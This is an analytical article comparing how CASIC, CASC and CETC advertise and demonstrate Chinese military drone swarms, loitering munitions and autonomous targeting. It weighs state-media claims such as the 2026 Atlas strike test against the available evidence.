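The state aircraft maker AVIC said more about a competing pair of jet drones, the Yunying-200 and Yunying-500, which it unveiled at the same show. According to Zhou, Chen and Yu (2026), in *年产量数万架，由“孔明”指挥*, AVIC builds them with pressed parts and laser welding borrowed from car factories, and several production lines together could turn out tens of thousands a year. That figure is for capacity and doesn't show that anyone has ordered or built that many. The drones cruise at Mach 0.5. AVIC gave no price, saying only that a Yunying-200 costs far less than an interceptor worth millions of dollars. It also advertises an AI command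 system called Kongming that shares information among the drones and plans their tactics, though a decoy raid on a fixed air defence site could be flown without it.

The WJ-010, at the bottom of CASIC's range, is a 6 kg drone that a soldier can throw by hand or launch from a catapult. Army Recognition's *AirShow China 2018* (2018) describes it as an armed development of the unarmed HW-100 Sparrowhawk. It flies at about 80 km/h and carries up to 1 kg, either reconnaissance equipment or a warhead with a sensor to guide it. With so small a load, it suits a squad that needs to see and hit a target over the next ridge, but it could do little to use up a missile battery's missiles.

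### Has the Chinese army adopted the CM-501?

At the Abu Dhabi arms fair in 2019, a company source told Novichkov that the PLA was expected to adopt the CM-501GA and CM-501XA. The source named the vehicles, a 6×6 armoured carrier and the mine-resistant CSK181, but a seller has reason to talk up such plans because foreign buyers prefer weapons that the army of the country of origin uses.

Later sources stated the claim more firmly. Army Recognition wrote that the army "will be equipped" with the system, and *CM-501* now lists the family as in PLA service from 2019 to the present. That starting date is the year of the company's prediction, which suggests that someone recorded an expected purchase as a completed one. No later public confirmation seems to exist. A few months before the Abu Dhabi fair, StrategyPage had warned that the Chinese military often passes over such export designs, at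 least at first.

There is better evidence for another Chinese loitering munition, the ASN-301. Army Recognition's *China Tests ASN-301 Anti-Radar Drone* reports that the PLA's Eastern Theater Command released footage of its own live-fire test of the weapon, which had previously been seen only at arms fairs.

As with the WJ-700, the lack of similar footage doesn't rule out adoption, perhaps under another name. A photograph of a CSK181 in army markings carrying the 12-cell launcher would be strong evidence of it. Without one, the 2019 statement remains a forecast by the seller, made more than seven years ago.

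## How CASC's and CETC's swarm systems compare

CASIC advertises drones and munitions that cooperate, but it hasn't shown software dividing the work among them. CETC, the defence electronics group, has shown its swarms on video since 2016. CASC, the rocket and satellite maker, has a stronger record of selling drones abroad and now offers a command system for mixed groups of them.

### From record flights to a truckload of drones

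CETC built its first well-known swarm with Tsinghua University and showed a film of it at Zhuhai in 2016. Popular Science's *China’s New Fleet Of Drones* (2016) describes at least a couple of dozen drones that flew in formation, exchanged data to work out new flight patterns, and searched a wide area. The drones carried no weapons, but a computer-generated sequence showed them hunting a missile launcher through a city and diving into it.

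Mönch's *Swarm Intelligence Key to Future Development* reports that CETC flew a swarm of 67 drones in 2016, beating a US Navy record of 50. In June 2017 CETC launched 119 fixed-wing drones by catapult and assembled them into several formations. Yicai Global reports a later launch of 200. A swarm of 200 has 19,900 pairs of drones that could collide, so each drone has to keep clear of its neighbours without waiting for a pilot. This is an achievement in flight control, but it has little to do with finding or choosing a target.

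CETC moved closer to a weapon in September 2020, when one of its institutes launched loitering munitions from tubes on a truck and from helicopters, according to TWZ's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box*. The truck had 48 tubes, and Tate (2020), writing for Janes, thought the PLA was likely to deploy such drones soon. The Defense Post reports that an operator designated the target and the drones then flew to it together without colliding. An earlier Chinese vehicle, displayed in 2018, carried eight CH-901 loitering munitions and launched them one at a time. An operator located the target on the munition's video.

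### The Atlas test

CETC's current system, Atlas, consists of a command vehicle, a support vehicle and the Swarm-2 launch vehicle, which debuted at Zhuhai in November 2024. On 25 March 2026 state television broadcast what it called the first full demonstration, held on a test range with three similar-looking targets. According to CCTV's *China's drone swarm system shows precision strike capabilities* (2026), the system scouted the area, picked out which of the three was a command vehicle and launched drones, which locked on in flight and struck that target. Zhang Wei, an engineer, told viewers that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the target and would now carry out "an autonomous strike".

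A Swarm-2 carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so launching them all takes about two and a half minutes. CCTV gives no flying speed, but at an assumed 150 km/h, the first drone would be nearly 6 km away when the last one left, and it would have to circle or slow down for all 48 to arrive together. A crew can also use the delay. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* (2026) explains that reconnaissance drones can go first and jamming drones can fly ahead of the attack drones. Others can carry radio relays.

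CCTV says that a single operator can control up to 96 drones, the load of two launch vehicles. Army Recognition also gives 96 as the limit for one command vehicle, which might hold several people. The number of operators matters for the decision to attack. If each of 96 drones reported one possible target every ten minutes, a lone operator would receive a report about every six seconds. One person can tell the swarm where to search but cannot look carefully at every report. CETC would have to add people, let software discard most of the reports, or let software approve attacks.

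The film is 79 seconds long. It shows drones leaving the launcher, an operator at work, the target on a screen, and a drone hitting it. This is a clear advance on 2016, when CETC could show a strike only in computer graphics. But viewers can't tell from the film who or what picked the vehicle. A random choice among the three targets would be right one time in three. An operator could also have clicked on the vehicle, or the engineers could have trained the software on those same three targets in the same light. If CETC had shuffled the targets and filmed ten correct choices in a row, the odds of doing so by luck would have been about 1 in 59,000. CCTV's list of shots mentions a "designated target", which could mean one chosen by a person or by software. The list ends with an animation of the swarm, and CCTV doesn't say how many drones took part in the test.

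Army Recognition interprets the launch sequence as a sign of operational maturity, but its account relies on Chinese state media, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened.

### "Zero signal"

CETC's boldest claim, made by its engineers in a 2026 state television video, is that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and operate "entirely on their own without human controls". Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, finds this somewhat credible because Chinese civilian firms make similar claims. One of them, Xuzhou Shuotai, advertises a target recognition module that fits on a small quadcopter. If the advertisement is accurate, the components are easy to get, but that doesn't show that CETC has made them work across 96 drones.

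"Signal" here could mean satellite navigation, the link to the operator, or the link between drones. A drone that loses satellite navigation can steer by its camera or by measuring its own movements, and one that loses its operator can continue with its existing plan. Losing contact with the other drones is harder to handle. If ten drones set out to attack ten vehicles and defenders shoot down two of the drones, the remaining eight can agree to leave out the two least important vehicles, provided they can still communicate. Otherwise, each flies to the vehicle it was assigned before launch, and the two vehicles assigned to the lost drones escape, however important they are. The eight drones would still, in a sense, be carrying out a mission together, but only because someone had divided up the targets beforehand.

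Viewers can't tell from television footage which of these CETC has achieved, because they can't see whether a radio link is working. Outsiders would need to run the jammer themselves, or at least measure the signals during a flight.

CETC gave a more modest account in September 2026. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports an article by the company's intelligent technology institute, which said that swarms of a single drone type were mature and could recover from losses, broken communications and interference. The institute said that keeping mixed swarms resilient under heavy jamming was still a challenge and that spotting small targets in cluttered surroundings needed improvement. It also complained of duplicated projects and hype, and warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. An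 institute that wants research money has some reason to list unsolved problems, but a seller's admission of weakness is generally more believable than its boasts. Picking one of three vehicles on a prepared range is also much easier than picking one on a crowded road.

The PLA is experimenting with swarms too. DroneXL (2026) reports that in January 2026 state television showed a test by the military's National University of Defence Technology in which one operator directed 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. Asia Society (2026) also says a single soldier could control the swarm. According to 3DTested, university researcher Xiang Xiaojia told CCTV that the drones coordinate through "autonomous negotiation"; the site adds that they can keep operating without contact with an operator. However, the test was run by a university rather than a combat unit, and no firm evidence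 ties it to Atlas.

Any swarm that attacks after losing contact needs permission in advance, and the PLA is still debating how much advance permission to give its own officers. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that the PLA's newspaper has run at least four articles since July 2026 on letting frontline commanders act without waiting for orders. According to one, troops in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". Another, by two air force researchers, described Ukrainian units that may strike without asking again if the target is inside their assigned area and they already have the authority.

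A programmer could write almost the same rule for a swarm. But the articles are about commanders, and in the most detailed one, major operations stay under central control. An army this cautious about its junior officers seems unlikely to let software act freely soon, although headquarters might find a program easier to trust than those officers.

### CASC's wingman and its command system

Much of CASC's swarm work comes from Feihong, a company within its Ninth Academy. Feihong's best-known aircraft is the FH-97A, a drone designed to accompany a crewed fighter as a "loyal wingman". It might fly ahead to look for enemy aircraft, carry extra missiles or jam radars. Feihong showed a first design, the FH-97, in 2021 and a heavily altered FH-97A in 2022, both as display models. At Zhuhai in 2026 it presented what looks like a real aircraft, shaped much like the 2021 design. *China’s FH-97A Loyal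 Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (Newdick, 2026) describes photographs of it taking off from a runway. Some pictures show Chinese air force insignia on the fuselage. If these pictures are authentic, the air force may be evaluating the drone, but a photograph at an operational base would be much better evidence.

Feihong is more explicit than CASIC or CETC about the decision to attack. It says, in Newdick's paraphrase, that the FH-97A can detect and engage targets on its own once a human operator has authorised the action. This may mean that a human approves each attack, as when a fighter pilot sees an aircraft on a screen and authorises the drone to attack it. But it could also mean that the pilot authorises the drone to engage any enemy aircraft in a certain area for the next ten minutes. Taken literally, the sentence puts detection after authorisation, so the pilot would be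 approving an attack before anyone had seen the target. However, a paraphrase of a sales claim is weak evidence for how the system works.

The FH-901, Feihong's loitering munition, is far smaller than CASIC's CM-501X. Defense Update's *A New Chinese Loitering Weapon Appears in Thailand* (2022) gives the FH-901 a take-off weight of 9 kg and a warhead of 3.5 kg, compared with about 170 kg and 20 kg for the CM-501X. The FH-901's batteries last over an hour at a cruising speed of 100 km/h, so it can fly about 100 km, but its radio link reaches only 15 km. Publicity in 2021 depicted it as a swarm weapon. A year later, CASC's export arm was offering it in Thailand as a canister-launched munition for special forces and counterinsurgency. Defense Update groups it with the 48-tube launcher as part of a Chinese swarm system, although the launcher comes from CETC.

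Feihong also makes Hongshan, a system for managing many uncrewed vehicles at once, which demonstrated coordinated swarm flight at the 2024 Zhuhai show. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 2026 version also connects uncrewed ground vehicles and boats. It combines reconnaissance reports, simulates the battle, produces strike plans with AI and assesses the results. Feihong doesn't explain who approves a plan, but it advertises "traceability", which suggests somebody can check afterwards where an order came from.

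CETC's institute says the industry has yet to master mixed swarms. CASC may be ahead, but the two companies may mean different things by the term. It is easier to build a drone and a boat that take orders from the same command post over a common interface than a pair that redistribute tasks between themselves when one breaks down. Liang describes both capabilities, but is more concrete about the common interface.

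For the 2026 show, Feihong announced that a command centre at Zhuhai would send orders to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 km away. The military commentator Song Zhongping told Liang that the remote end needs autonomous decision-making to make up for satellite delays. An order sent through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to arrive, and the operator sees the result a quarter of a second later. That delay wouldn't prevent an operator from approving a target, but an FH-901 diving at 288 km/h covers 40 m in that half second, so a distant operator couldn't steer it into a truck by hand. Automatic homing would solve this problem without any software that chooses targets.

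### Cheap drones and export customers

Another part of CASC, the China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics, makes the CH drones. Its new CH-1B and CH-1C are part of the same shift towards cheap aircraft as CASIC's low-cost attack drone. Deng (2026), in *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*, reports that the academy designed both for low cost and mass production, with the CH-1B intended for endurance and the CH-1C for speed.

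The larger CH-9 competes more directly with the WJ-700. It has a maximum take-off weight of 5 tonnes and can fly for up to 40 hours with a full load of weapons, according to Zhao (2026) in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*. That is twice the endurance CASIC gives for the WJ-700, though the CH-9 carries only 490 kg of munitions. Kadidal (2024) noted in *PLA Air Force showcases new reconnaissance-strike UCAV* that an air force drone on show in 2024 looked similar to the CH-9. CASC may therefore also have a customer at home.

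CASC's export record is the clearest difference between it and CASIC. Iraq's crashes with the CH-4B reflect badly on the aircraft, but they show how it performed in service with a buyer, and CASIC's WJ-700 has no comparable public record. CASC was also offering coordination between its export models by 2016, when Popular Science reported that a data link let the controllers of a CH-5 run joint missions with the smaller CH-3 and CH-4.

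Neither company dominates the world market. The United States and Iran accounted for 86 percent of military drone exports, according to data from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade, cited in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). Δημητράτος (2026), in *SIPRI*, dates the figure to 2022–2025. All other exporters, including China and Turkey, shared the remaining 14 percent.

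### The three companies side by side

| | CASIC | CASC | CETC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is coordinated | WJ-700s, missiles and low-cost attack drones; separately, a swarm of small drones | FH-97A with crewed fighters; air, ground and sea vehicles under Hongshan | Small fixed-wing drones with different payloads |
| Drones per operator | No known figure | No known figure | Up to 96 |
| Who or what identifies the target | Unclear for the WJ-700S; operator or seeker for the CM-501X | The FH-97A itself, according to Feihong; an operator for the CH-901 | An operator in 2020; software in 2026, according to CETC |
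| Decision to attack | No explicit statement | A person authorises the FH-97A beforehand | "Autonomous strike"; the operator's role is unexplained |
| Best evidence | Film of single aircraft in flight; company statements on coordination | Foreign service for the CH-4B; flight photographs for the FH-97A; company statements for the 2026 Hongshan | Film of the Atlas test |
| Known users | Turkmenistan (WJ-600A/D) | Iraq (CH-4B) | None confirmed for Atlas |

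The evidence of swarming is best for CETC. The evidence for CASC's older drones is stronger than any for CETC's systems, but it concerns aircraft that crews fly one at a time.

### Is CASIC behind in swarming?

The best evidence that CASIC was behind in drone swarms comes from its own chief drone engineer, Ma Hongzhong, who said in November 2022 that the company was still verifying the key technology of its small-drone swarm. CETC had flown 119 drones together five years earlier and launched a swarm from a truck two years earlier.

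CASIC's products also make swarm trials expensive. A trial with 96 CM-501Xs would use more than 16 tonnes of jet-powered munitions, while CETC's drones are small enough for 48 to fit on one vehicle. Engineers improve swarm software through repeated test flights, so a company with small, cheap drones can learn faster. CASIC could have practised with something like its 6 kg WJ-010, but it hasn't shown a swarm of them.

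CASIC may well have simply published less, too. CETC sells electronics and software, so a film of coordinated drones shows off its main product. CASIC mostly sells missiles and air defences. Its products at the 2022 show included the ZR-1500, a system for shooting drones down, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s anti-drone defences to take centre stage at the Zhuhai air show*. Because CASIC sells both attack drones and defences against them, it has some reason to keep quiet about how its own attacks would work. Most of what it offers also doesn't require a swarm. A single WJ-700 can find a target for a missile, and decoys can follow a timetable.

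CASIC was early in at least one related field, tailless drones. It says its Tianying first flew about eight years before CASC's CH-7, which has a similar shape and role and first flew in December 2025.

CASIC was probably behind CETC in 2022. It is much harder to say whether it still is four years later, because its claims for the CM-501X/M and the new attack drone don't specify whether software coordinates them. CETC's lead is also narrower than the Atlas film suggests. The lead is well documented for launching many small drones and keeping them in formation, but the only evidence for target recognition is that CETC's system once picked one vehicle out of three.
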